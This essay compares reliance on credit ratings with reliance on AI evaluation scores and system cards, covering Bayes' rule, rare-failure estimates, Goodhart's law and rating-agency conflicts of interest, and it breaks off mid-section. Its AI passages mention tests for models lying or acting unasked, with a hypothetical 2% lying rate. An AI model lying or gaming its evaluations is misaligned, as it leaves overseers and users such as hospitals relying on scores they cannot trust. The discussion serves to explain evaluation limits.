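# Relying on third-party ratings and evaluation scores, and how that reliance fails under stress

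## What ratings and evaluation scores are, and why people rely on them

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, given as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Companies, cities and governments borrow by selling bonds, which are loans divided into pieces that investors can trade. Many bond buyers look at the rating and never study the borrower's accounts. Companies that build AI systems now publish comparable evaluations, testing what a model can do and how it behaves before they release it. Like those bond buyers, outsiders rely on someone else's checks, treating the results as evidence of whether the release is safe.

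Relying on ratings often works, but it has also failed badly. In 2007 and 2008, American homeowners began to default on their mortgages, and many highly rated securities built on those mortgages lost value. According to the Mercatus Center's *A Brief History of Credit Rating Agencies*, the poor quality of the ratings became apparent only then.

### How an agency makes a credit rating

The borrower, or issuer, normally starts the process by asking for a rating, and usually pays for it. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) describes the next steps at S&P, one of the three largest agencies along with Moody's and Fitch. A lead analyst, often with a team of specialists, makes a first evaluation and meets the issuer's management. For a company, the analysis covers the risks of its country and industry, its competitive position, its cash flow and its debts. The analysts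 then adjust for factors such as financial policy, the quality of management, and any help a parent group or government might give. The lead analyst recommends a grade and a committee votes on it. The agency tells the issuer, publishes the grade, and keeps monitoring the issuer in case the grade needs to change. A few agencies instead put financial data through a mathematical model, with little room for an analyst's judgment.

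A credit rating is not an audit. S&P Global Ratings (2025) states in its definitions that it undertakes no duty to independently verify the information it receives, and Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023) carries a similar warning. An investor who relies on a rating is therefore also relying on what the issuer told the agency.

Agencies also grade slices of pooled loans. An investment bank gathers mortgages or car loans into a pool, and a company set up for the purpose buys the pool with money from investors. Each investor gets a tranche, which is a slice of the claims on the pool, and the tranches are ranked by which bears losses first. If a $100 million pool has a bottom tranche of $10 million, a middle one of $15 million and a top one of $75 million, a $12 million loss wipes out the bottom tranche and takes $2 million from the middle one, while the top one loses nothing. Because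 the lower tranches absorb losses first, a pool of mediocre loans can yield a large tranche with a very high grade.

The S&P scale runs from AAA down to D, which means default. Plus and minus signs subdivide most of the letter grades, and each step, such as from A to A-, is called a notch. Moody's writes its letters differently (Aaa, Aa, A, Baa) and uses the numbers 1 to 3 where S&P uses signs. Ratings of BBB- or higher, or Baa3 or higher at Moody's, count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade.

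### What the letter means, and what it leaves out

An agency that rates one bond AA and another BBB judges the first less likely to default, without giving a probability for either. S&P Global Ratings and Moody's both describe their ratings as relative opinions, although Moody's also considers how much investors would lose in a default.

In practice the distinction is less clear. S&P Global Ratings ties a stress scenario to each rating category, so that a given rating should represent about the same creditworthiness across industries and over time. *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability* (Cantor and Mann, 2006) explains that Moody's aims to keep defaults among investment-grade borrowers rare. Investors understandably read a rough level of safety into a rating, but that level changes over time. Sheridan (2026), writing for an Australian bond broker, cites S&P five-year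 default rates of 0.41% for bonds rated A- and 2.31% for those rated BBB-. For 2019, he gives 0.68% and 3.44%.

In ordinary times, credit ratings rank borrowers well by their risk of default. Of the 130 companies that defaulted in 2024 and had a rating at the start of the year, 97 were already in the lowest categories, CCC to C, according to S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025). KBRA (2026), a smaller agency, found that over ten years its speculative-grade ratings defaulted at nearly 18 times the rate of its investment-grade ones. These are the agencies' own figures, and KBRA's data begin in 2011, after the financial crisis. The S&P count also includes ratings given shortly before default, when the trouble may have been obvious.

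Rating agencies also try to keep their letter grades stable. Their analysts look past the ordinary swings of the business cycle and change a grade when they think a borrower's long-run position has changed, a practice known as rating "through the cycle". Many investors want stable grades because trading in response to a change costs money. Some fund managers, for example, must sell a bond once it drops below investment grade. If the grade fell in March and recovered in May, they would pay to sell the bond and again to buy it back.

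Cantor and Mann, who both worked at Moody's, tried to measure how much accuracy Moody's loses by keeping its grades steady. They compared Moody's grades with a second set that a model derived from share prices, for 2,820 companies between 1999 and 2005, of which 299 defaulted. Their measure of accuracy runs from zero, for grades assigned at random, to 100%, where every company that defaults within a year ranked below every company that does not. The share-price grades scored 84.6% and Moody's slightly more than 80%, but about 78% of Moody's grades stayed the same over a year, against only 13.7% of the share-price grades. When Cantor and Mann let the share-price grades change only after a gap reached five notches, the two sets were about equally steady and Moody's was slightly more accurate. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated rule might have favoured the share-price grades.

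It is unsettled whether ratings must be less accurate to be steady. *Rating Through-the-Cycle* (Kiff and Kisser, 2018) found no such tradeoff in banks' internal ratings, but this may not apply to the agencies. *A Point-in-Time Perspective on Through-the-Cycle Ratings* (Altman and Rijken, 2006) cites surveys in which most investors thought the agencies were too slow. Some delay does seem to come with the method, because an analyst who waits to see whether bad news will last will react late when it does.

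Other things fall outside the letter altogether. S&P Global Ratings says that its grades are not recommendations to buy or sell, nor "a measure of asset value". An AAA bond can be overpriced. It can also be hard to sell. Suppose an insurer owns an AAA bond that falls due in ten years, and needs cash this week. The borrower is sound and will make every payment. If the usual buyers have disappeared, the insurer may have to take 85 cents on the dollar, or may get no offer at all, and the agency will still have been right about the borrower. (Analysts do examine liquidity, but they mean the borrower's access to cash, not the bondholder's chance of finding a buyer.)

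That gap mattered before the crisis. Banks sponsored investment vehicles that bought tranches of mortgage-related debt and funded the purchases by selling short-term paper. High grades on the tranches led to high grades on the paper. The Mercatus Center observes that the ratings apparently ignored liquidity risk, although the vehicles had to keep finding buyers for new paper as the old paper came due.

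### Why it can be reasonable to rely on someone else's check

Suppose a proper study of a bond issue costs $50,000, and 200 funds each want to buy $1 million of the bonds. If every fund does its own study, each spends 5% of its holding, perhaps a whole year's interest, and together they spend $10 million to learn much the same thing. An agency can do one study for all of them, and relying on it is often the only sensible choice for a holding of that size. But a mistake in that study then affects all 200 funds.

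Moody's publishes its ratings on the understanding that investors will also do their own analysis of each security. But in *The Value of Ratings*, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) cite research suggesting that financial institutions have limited incentives to do this, especially for highly rated debt.

Ratings also help people control those who invest for them. A pension fund that worries its manager will gamble with money that is not his own can forbid him to buy anything below investment grade. Cantor and Mann describe such rules as common. The fund then needs a grade that the manager cannot dispute, and an outside agency's published rating provides one.

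### Moody's railroad ratings of 1909

It is hard to tell today whether investors respond to a rating because they learn something from it or because a rule requires them to. Bernstein and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the first bond ratings, which John Moody published in April 1909, more than twenty years before American regulators began to use ratings.

Moody had lost his earlier business, a publisher of financial manuals, after the Panic of 1907. His new book graded nearly 1,300 railroad bonds on an 11-step scale from Aaa to E. He sold it to investors, took no advertising and charged the railroads nothing. He had little inside information. He relied mainly on the share of a railroad's earnings left after it had paid the interest on a bond and on all the debts ranking ahead of it, which anyone could have calculated from a rival manual. A few such public figures explain more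 than 80% of the variation in his grades between railroads.

The researchers first looked at yields. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. They sorted railroads into four groups by the average yield on their bonds before April 1909, and picked out those that Moody graded worse than was typical for their group. For a year before the grades were published, these railroads' yields had moved in step with those of other bonds that would receive the same grade. Over about six months after publication, they gradually rose by an estimated 14 to 26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or roughly 3 to 5% of the average yield. The rise was about 30 basis points for railroads with no leading bankers on their boards and almost zero for those with at least three, presumably because investors already trusted the bankers to keep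 watch.

The second test concerned the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a dealer will buy and sell a bond. Dealers widen the gap when they fear that the other side knows more than they do. In a simple comparison, the spreads of rated bonds narrowed by 54 basis points relative to those of unrated ones. But Moody had chosen which railroads to cover, so the comparison may not be fair. The researchers therefore used the fact that when he covered a railroad, he graded all its bonds, including obscure ones that he would otherwise have ignored. An obscure bond could get a grade merely because the same railroad had better bonds outstanding. By this estimate, the spread narrowed by 298 basis points.

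That second figure is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. It is larger than the average spread on rated bonds, and it applies to bonds that hardly traded and already had very wide spreads. Only about 7% of the bonds in the sample were unrated, so the comparison group is small.

The yield result may simply mean that investors believed Moody, right or wrong, and sold what he marked down. Bernstein and colleagues think this is unlikely, because prices had not reversed a year later and because investment bankers, who stood to profit from other people's mistakes, fought the ratings bitterly. The bankers' hostility is good evidence, but the lack of a reversal within a year is less convincing, since railroad bonds ran for a long time and a year would seldom show whether one was safe. The study does not test whether the grades were accurate, though it cites later research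 in which they predicted defaults well.

So a simple grade moved prices in a market full of people with money at stake, even though no law backed it and it contained little new information. Moody seems to have put the information in a form that ordinary investors could use, which would also make a bad grade spread just as fast as a good one. Ratings caught on quickly, and by 1928, according to Bernstein and colleagues, 98% of American corporate debt had one.

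### Evaluation scores for AI systems

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose AI model and wants to release it next month, and a hospital group is considering letting the model handle patient records. The hospital group cannot examine the model's inner workings and has no staff who could test it properly, but it can read the developer's account of the tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how such tests usually go.

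An evaluation score is the result of a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Some of these tests measure capability. For example, if a developer gives a model 200 hacking exercises and it completes 130, its score is 65%. If many developers use the same exercises and mark them in the same way, the set is a benchmark, and people can use it to compare models. A high score on these exercises may help to sell the model to programmers, but unlike a high credit rating, it also means that a criminal could do more harm with the model, and the developer may respond by making the public version refuse certain requests.

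Testers also look for bad behaviour by putting the model in situations where it could lie, or do things nobody asked it to do, and counting how often it does. If the count is too high, the developer may disclose the problem or postpone the release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of tests and fixes that continues until the developer decides whether to release the model.

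When the developer releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. NPR found that system cards can give little detail about how the developer got the results. The hospital group may learn that the model lied in 2% of test conversations, but not what those conversations were about.

It also matters who ran the test. The developer has the fullest access to the model, and it decides which of its results to publish. A private third party, such as a specialist nonprofit, may know more about biology or hacking and think of tests that the developer did not, but it usually needs the developer's permission to see a model before release. A government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, has no product to sell, but it may still depend on the developer for early access, and it answers to ministers who have their own aims. A system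 card can include results from all three, so a reader who treats every number in it as the same kind of evidence will misjudge some of them.

An evaluation score, like a credit rating, means something narrower than what people use it for. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to be sure results hold outside the test setting. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce still counted them among the best evidence the industry has. These views are compatible. A score of 65% on hacking exercises shows how a system performed on those exercises, but someone has to judge what it implies for a hospital's network.

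The hospital group is in some ways worse off than the insurer with its AAA bond. Rating agencies use scales that investors have relied on for a century, and can check their ratings against long records of defaults. AI evaluators have no common scale for a model's overall safety and no comparable record of harm to check their scores against. Neither buyer can repeat the work behind the grade, but both have sensible reasons to rely on it anyway. It is hard for either to know when the grade no longer justifies confidence.

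## How much a good grade should raise confidence

A buyer can work out how much a good grade should reassure her by using Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising a probability given new evidence. She needs to know how common unsafe products are, how often safe products pass the test, and how often unsafe ones do.

Suppose that 10% of products are unsafe, that safe products pass 95% of the time, and that unsafe ones pass 20% of the time. The product could be a bond or an AI model, and a pass is any grade good enough to act on. Of 10,000 products, 1,000 are unsafe, and 200 of those pass. The other 9,000 are safe, and 8,550 of them pass. So 200 of the 8,750 products that pass are unsafe, which means a pass lowers the chance that a product is unsafe from 10% to about 2.3%.

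As a formula:

P(unsafe | pass) = P(unsafe) × P(pass | unsafe) ÷ [P(unsafe) × P(pass | unsafe) + P(safe) × P(pass | safe)]

= 0.10 × 0.20 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

Doctors use the same rule to interpret diagnostic tests. *Subjectivity of pre-test probability value* discusses the controversy over the starting figure, here the 10%, which often rests on someone's judgment. If half of all products were unsafe instead, a product that passed the same rater would still have a 17% chance of being unsafe. If only one in 100 were unsafe, the chance after a pass would be 0.2%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* likewise explains that a negative result should reassure a patient less when the disease is more common. Bond investors can take a rough starting figure from past defaults, but someone considering a new kind of AI model has to guess.

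### Asking more than one rater

Now suppose the maker takes its product to three raters, who make their mistakes independently, and publishes any pass it gets. An unsafe product fails all three tests only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so its chance of at least one pass rises from 20% to 49%. Almost every safe product gets a pass too. About 5.1% of products with a published pass are now unsafe. Rating shopping has more than doubled the buyer's risk, even though no rater has lowered its standards. She sees one certificate and doesn't know about any failed tests, so she still thinks the risk is 2.3%.

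If she requires a pass from all three raters, an unsafe product gets through only 0.8% of the time, and the chance that an approved product is unsafe drops to about 0.1%. But about 14% of safe products now fail at least one test, compared with 5% with a single rater.

This only works if the raters' errors are independent. Raters who use the same method and data may pass and fail exactly the same products. Three passes then contain no more information than one, and the figure is 2.3% again.

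Even a small overlap in what raters miss makes several passes much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose that one unsafe product in ten has a flaw that none of the raters looks for, and that each rater still passes 20% of unsafe products overall, with otherwise independent errors. Three passes now leave a 1.3% chance that the product is unsafe, more than ten times the figure for fully independent raters. The buyer cannot tell from the certificates whether the raters' errors overlap.

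### When conditions change

To get the 20% pass rate for unsafe products, someone had to test products that later turned out to be unsafe and count how many had passed. That rate may not hold under new conditions. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve for the joint assessment*, a paper on medical tests, notes that treating a test's error rates as fixed assumes that nothing except the disease affects the result.

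Suppose makers switch to a new material that the test's designers never considered, and unsafe products now pass 60% of the time. Of the 10,000 products, 600 unsafe ones pass alongside the same 8,550 safe ones, and the chance that an approved product is unsafe rises to about 6.6%. The share of all products that pass rises only from 87.5% to 91.5%, and a rater who tracks that share could easily attribute the increase to better products.

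### No failures in 300 trials

Buyers also take comfort from a record without failures. Suppose a tester tries a product 300 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at higher failure rates it would be smaller. The tester can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate just below that, which would mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses.

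After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, as long as *n* is more than 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. Drug companies also use it when a suspected side effect never appears in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. A tester would need three million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one in a million.

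The true failure rate may be far below this limit. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious estimate can backfire when used in later decisions, and recommends drawing on whatever is already known about the risk. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends heavily on the tester's starting assumption. If she starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 300 trials without a failure should lead her to expect a rate of about 0.33%, or 3,300 failures in a million uses. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that.

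The upper limit on the failure rate holds only if the trials resemble real use and the tester notices the failures. If she misses half of them, a 1% limit becomes 2%. When a study reports that a treatment caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

These limits matter for AI models because the models are used so heavily. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. A model can also answer the same query differently each time, so it may refuse a dangerous request 99 times and comply once. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failure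 estimates that were near zero after a few tries and settled at a higher level only after many more.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes an experiment that collected 9,000 answers from each model, using 90 prompts. The expected number of incidents is the average failure rate multiplied by the number of queries the model will receive. That number depends on whether failures include only harmful answers, any answer where the model should have refused, or gibberish as well.

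Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, tried to forecast failures too rare to show up in a small test. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each query, then extended the trend among the ten riskiest queries to a much larger number of queries. In tests of whether people could get dangerous chemical or biological information, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is a wide margin, but such a forecast is much more informative than a small test that finds no failures. The method also assumes that the public's queries resemble the test queries, so it does not help when conditions change.

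### Goodhart's law

So far the makers have only shopped around, but once their sales depend on passing the test, they have a reason to do more. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical relationships tend to break down when people try to use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

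Regressional Goodhart, the mildest form of Goodhart's law, comes from luck. Suppose products score 50 points on average, half of the variation in scores is luck, and a buyer picks a product with 80 points. Her best guess of its true quality is 65, because a product with such a high score has probably been lucky as well as good. It is still a better choice than one with 70 points. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this variant seems the easiest to beat, since a buyer who knows how noisy the scores are can correct for it with Bayes' rule.

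In extremal Goodhart, a measure works over an ordinary range and fails beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. An engineer who relies on such gauges to compare sites will underestimate the danger at the windiest ones. This error is harder to correct because ordinary readings can't be used to estimate its size.

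Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what it is supposed to measure. Pupils don't learn more when their teacher simply raises their grades. An action can also accidentally change the relationship between the measure and what it measures. For example, a company that uses wind measurements to choose a site for its windmills may find that the windmills slow the wind.

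Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant say may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A maker of unsafe products could similarly find out which defects the rater checks for and fix only those. If that raised the pass rate of unsafe products from 20% to 60%, the buyer's risk would be 6.6%, the same as when the new material defeated the test.

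The harm from relying on a high score depends partly on how large the score's errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how often very large errors occur. If a rater is never off by more than five points, a product with a top score must be nearly that good. But if the rater occasionally gives a terrible product a perfect score, and few good products get one, a buyer who accepts only perfect scores may end up with mostly terrible products.

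### Grades that fail only under stress

Some graders make errors every year, and others only when conditions are bad. For example, two agencies might each give an AAA grade to 1,000 bonds, with investors expecting one bond in each group to default per year. The first agency's group has five defaults every year. The second agency's group has one default in an ordinary year and 80 in a crash, which happens in about one year in twenty. Over the long run, both groups average about five defaults a year.

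Investors would soon notice the first agency's errors. After five years they would have counted about 25 defaults instead of five, and they could treat its AAA as a lower grade. The second agency's record would match investors' expectations until a crash came, and about 60% of ten-year periods would contain no crash. Its errors would also be concentrated in crashes, when borrowers tend to fail together, and an insurer that could absorb five defaults a year might not survive 80 at once.

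More calm years would not help investors spot the second agency. In the first example, a pass was reassuring because safe products were more likely to pass than unsafe ones. But a good record in calm years is just as likely from an agency whose grades will fail in a crash as from one whose grades will hold up. By Bayes' rule, that record should not change investors' doubts about how the grades will perform in a crash. A larger sample of bonds from calm years would only make their estimate for calm years more precise.

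Models of financial risk can disagree much more in a crisis than they usually do. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) compared six common methods of estimating the loss that an investor should exceed on only one day in 100. It divided each day's highest estimate by the lowest, so a ratio of 1 means perfect agreement. For the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the ratio averaged 1.76 between 1974 and 2012. It never went above 2.3 during the recessions that began in 1980, 1981, 1990 and 2001, but it peaked at 9.52 in the crash of 1987 and at 6.74 in the recession that began in December 2007.

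The ratio measures disagreement rather than error, and it increases partly because some of the methods react more strongly to recent price swings. Still, when one estimate is nine times another, at least one must be badly wrong. Danielsson and colleagues found no obvious way to identify the best of the six methods, and none consistently gave the highest or lowest figure.

They suggest that the methods gave similar results in calm periods partly because banks and regulators had adopted them for their performance outside crises, and might well have rejected any whose results differed sharply from the rest. An investor who was reassured by six matching estimates may therefore have been little better off than the buyer with three identical raters.

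Danielsson and colleagues suspect that the models perform poorly in crises for two reasons. Crises are rare, so modellers have few to learn from and must fill the gap with assumptions. The models also treat a crisis as a shock from outside the market, when the behaviour of the people in the market helps to create it. A December 2024 column on Danielsson's website, Models and Risk, argues that banks in a crisis suddenly stop pursuing profits and try to survive, which makes statistics from normal times useless. If that is right, we could learn little about a crash from even a very long record of calm trading, because the banks were still trying to make money at the time.

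## Who pays for a credit rating, and what that does to it

If an agency's mistakes become visible only in a crash, it can give generous grades for years before investors notice. Its incentive to do so depends largely on who pays it. John Moody sold his railroad ratings to investors, who wanted to know which bonds might fail. Agencies now earn most of their rating income from the companies and banks whose debt they grade. These customers want high grades, which let them borrow more cheaply.

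### From selling books to charging borrowers

Poor's, Standard Statistics and Fitch followed Moody into the business between 1916 and 1924. All of them relied on subscribers, who could easily pass a rating on to someone who had not paid. In the early 1970s the agencies began to charge issuers instead, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, attribute the switch partly to high-speed photocopiers, which made rating books much easier to copy. One benefit of the change was that the agencies could now publish their grades to everyone for free.

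The typical fee for rating a new long-term corporate bond is 0.04% to 0.05% of the amount borrowed, or $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million issue. In 2007, Moody's earned $1.78 billion from ratings, out of total revenue of $2.26 billion.

Issuers often pay in two steps. Jeon and Lovo quote the law professor John Coffee, who told Congress that an issuer pays one fee to consult the agency and learn its likely grade, and a second if it wants the agency to deliver the rating. An issuer that dislikes the likely grade can decline to pay the second fee, and investors never learn what that grade was.

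This arrangement makes it easy for an issuer to shop for the best rating. An agency can also grade more leniently to win the second fee. A rule requiring issuers to publish every grade they received would end the shopping, but it would not stop agencies from being lenient.

### When reputation restrains an agency

The agencies have long replied that leniency would hurt their own business. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite Thomas McGuire, a former executive vice president of Moody's, who in 1995 called the agency's track record its "bread and butter". Issuers pay for a grade only because investors trust it, so an agency that loses investors' trust should also lose its customers.

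Whether this is enough depends on the sums involved. Suppose an agency could earn an extra $3 million this year by giving soft grades to a new type of security. There is a 20% chance that investors will find out, and if they do, the agency will lose a corporate bond business worth $50 million in future profits. The expected loss is $10 million, so the agency does better by grading honestly. Now suppose the new market grows until soft grades would bring in $15 million. The agency then does better by being lenient, although its chance of getting caught is the same.

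Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. They show that concern for its reputation keeps an agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be too lax, and it is certain to inflate its grades when its reputation is good enough. A trusted agency's grade is worth more to someone selling doubtful bonds, so an agency can build up trust with honest grades and then exploit it.

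Mathis and colleagues support their theory with data on securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. Other things being equal, the share of these securities with an AAA grade rose over the eight years they studied. Their model predicts this rise, but it could also have happened because the agencies sincerely became too optimistic about mortgages.

Other economists have more faith in reputation. In Cole and Cooley's model in *Rating Agencies*, reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them. Some distortion remains, but only because issuers don't have to disclose the ratings they buy.

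### Why a boom weakens the restraint

The value of a good reputation also changes with the economy. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro say this value depends on factors including fee income, default rates, competition to hire analysts, and expectations about the future.

In a boom, most of these factors could make an agency more lenient. Few borrowers default, so investors have little chance of noticing that a grade was too high. If that chance falls from 20% to 5% in the example above, the agency's expected loss drops from $10 million to $2.5 million, and lenient grades worth $3 million become profitable. Fees are also higher than usual. Becker and Milbourn point out that a temporary expansion makes cheating more tempting, because current profits are large compared with the future profits the agency would risk. And if banks offer good analysts more money,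 accurate ratings cost more to produce.

Investors may be less careful as well. Becker and Milbourn describe a model by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro in which agencies inflate ratings more readily when more investors take them at face value. If years of rising prices make investors more trusting, inflating ratings also becomes more profitable.

### Why complex securities invite shopping

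Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that the arrangement caused so much trouble thirty years later because securities had become more complex.

Suppose three honest agencies study a simple bond and estimate its chance of default at 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2%. The issuer gains almost nothing by shopping around and publishing only the lowest estimate. For a complicated security with the same true risk, the estimates might be 0.3%, 1.1% and 1.9%. The average is still 1.1%, but the issuer can now mislead buyers by publishing only the 0.3% estimate, like the maker that took its product to three raters.

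Ratings shopping works best on investors who don't ask why a security has only one rating. An alert investor could protect herself by asking, and by assuming that any unpublished ratings were lower.

It also works only if an issuer can stop an agency from publishing a rating. Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, because they can work from its public accounts. But the issuer of a complex mortgage security can avoid a rating by withholding the details of the loans.

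### What happened when Fitch grew

Politicians and regulators have often called for more competition among agencies. Becker and Milbourn tested whether it helps by studying the growth of Fitch, which had long been much smaller than Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, truck and pipeline transport. Becker and Milbourn could therefore check whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more where Fitch grew faster.

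They found that the two older agencies became more generous. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, company ratings averaged 0.19 notches higher, equivalent to raising about one company in five by one notch. After the researchers allowed for each company's finances and permanent characteristics, the estimate fell to about one in nine and was less statistically certain. For individual bonds it was about one in 17.

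The ratings also became less closely tied to bond yields and worse at predicting defaults. In one test, when Fitch's share was low, companies with speculative-grade ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with investment-grade ratings, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits Moody's and S&P could expect from a good reputation, which gave them less reason to protect it. Rating shopping is a poor explanation, since a company could not easily avoid either agency. The researchers also found that accounting figures predicted defaults at least as well in the industries where Fitch had grown fastest as in others. This suggests that the ratings themselves had deteriorated, rather than that defaults in those industries were harder to predict.

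In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute Becker and Milbourn's result. They used the same measure of competition but controlled differently for unobserved industry characteristics, and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for permanent differences between industries, so the disagreement is probably about influences that changed over time.

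Evidence from other markets is mixed on whether competition loosens rating standards. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, another competitor, did. Jeon and Lovo cite research on insurance company ratings, where A. M. Best had been the only agency until S&P entered and applied stricter standards.

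Becker and Milbourn measured what happened when issuers had another agency to pay. Even if they are right, their study does not compare issuer-pays with an alternative, and the changes in ratings they found are far too small to explain how AAA-rated mortgage securities could collapse.

### How analysts departed from their own model

Ratings of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) provide more direct evidence. A CDO is a pool of debts whose payments an issuer sells in tranches. Before the crisis, many CDOs held tranches of mortgage securities. To rate a CDO, an agency's analysts ran a model that estimated the largest top tranche that would deserve an AAA grade. They could then give that grade to a larger or smaller tranche than the model estimated.

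Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained one of the three big agencies' model results for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, the AAA-rated share of a CDO was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied, and 84% of the adjustments were upward. The analysts added the most AAA debt where the model allowed the least. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model allowed an average AAA share of 42.6%, but the actual average was 69.4%. For a $500 million CDO, that would mean $347 million of AAA debt instead of $213 million. In the highest fifth, where the model already allowed about 85%, the analysts added almost nothing.

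The evidence suggests that experienced analysts were not just correcting a model that was too harsh on some CDOs. The managers' experience and protections such as insurance did not account for the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments in their favor also suffered worse downgrades later, which we would not expect if the analysts had been correcting the model's mistakes.

The agency also departed from its own standard for how often an AAA tranche should default. Only 1.4% of the CDOs issued before April 2007 met that standard, and most of the others met only the AA standard. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its standards, its AAA tranches would have received an average rating of BBB. They put the difference in value at about $86 billion across the sample.

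The way banks arranged these deals gave them considerable influence. They could use the agencies' software for free, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. The sale usually depended on particular grades. If the bank and the agency could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency. The ratings team dealt with the banks and assigned the original grades, while a surveillance team checked the CDOs afterwards. Both used the same model. For 355 CDOs, Griffin and Tang compared the ratings team's original assumptions with those in the first surveillance report, which came within 180 days.

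The surveillance team was more pessimistic. On average, it assumed a default correlation (the degree to which borrowers default together) about 15% higher. It also judged the debts in the pool to be at least one notch worse in 36.8% of cases, and at least one notch better in only 9.9%. These differences were already large before the mortgage market deteriorated in 2007, and they remained when Griffin and Tang looked only at CDOs whose pools were almost complete when the agency rated them.

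The team that did not have to please the banks was also more accurate. The odds of a more severe downgrade were higher when its measure of correlation was above the ratings team's. The estimated increase was about 9% at the average gap of 0.116, and the odds roughly doubled at a gap of one unit, which is very large. Once the researchers accounted for correlation, the teams' disagreement about the quality of the debts did not help to predict downgrades.

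The agency's response to this information is more damaging. By the surveillance team's figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that no longer passed the AAA test, yet the agency had not downgraded those tranches by the time of the first surveillance report. An honest mistake by the ratings team could explain the original ratings, but it is harder to explain why the agency kept them after its own staff had produced worse figures.

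None of this directly shows what the analysts were thinking. Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, had examined S&P and found no evidence that it had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang acknowledge that the examination's evidence of mishandling was mostly a few embarrassing emails among more than two million. The case for a conflict of interest rests mainly on the pattern of the adjustments and the contrast between the two teams.

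### How much rating shopping can explain

If issuers shopped for ratings, securities with only one rating should have done worse than others, because some of the agencies that didn't rate them would have given them lower grades. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) tested this on about 30,000 tranches that had gone into CDOs, using their grades at issue and in January 2008.

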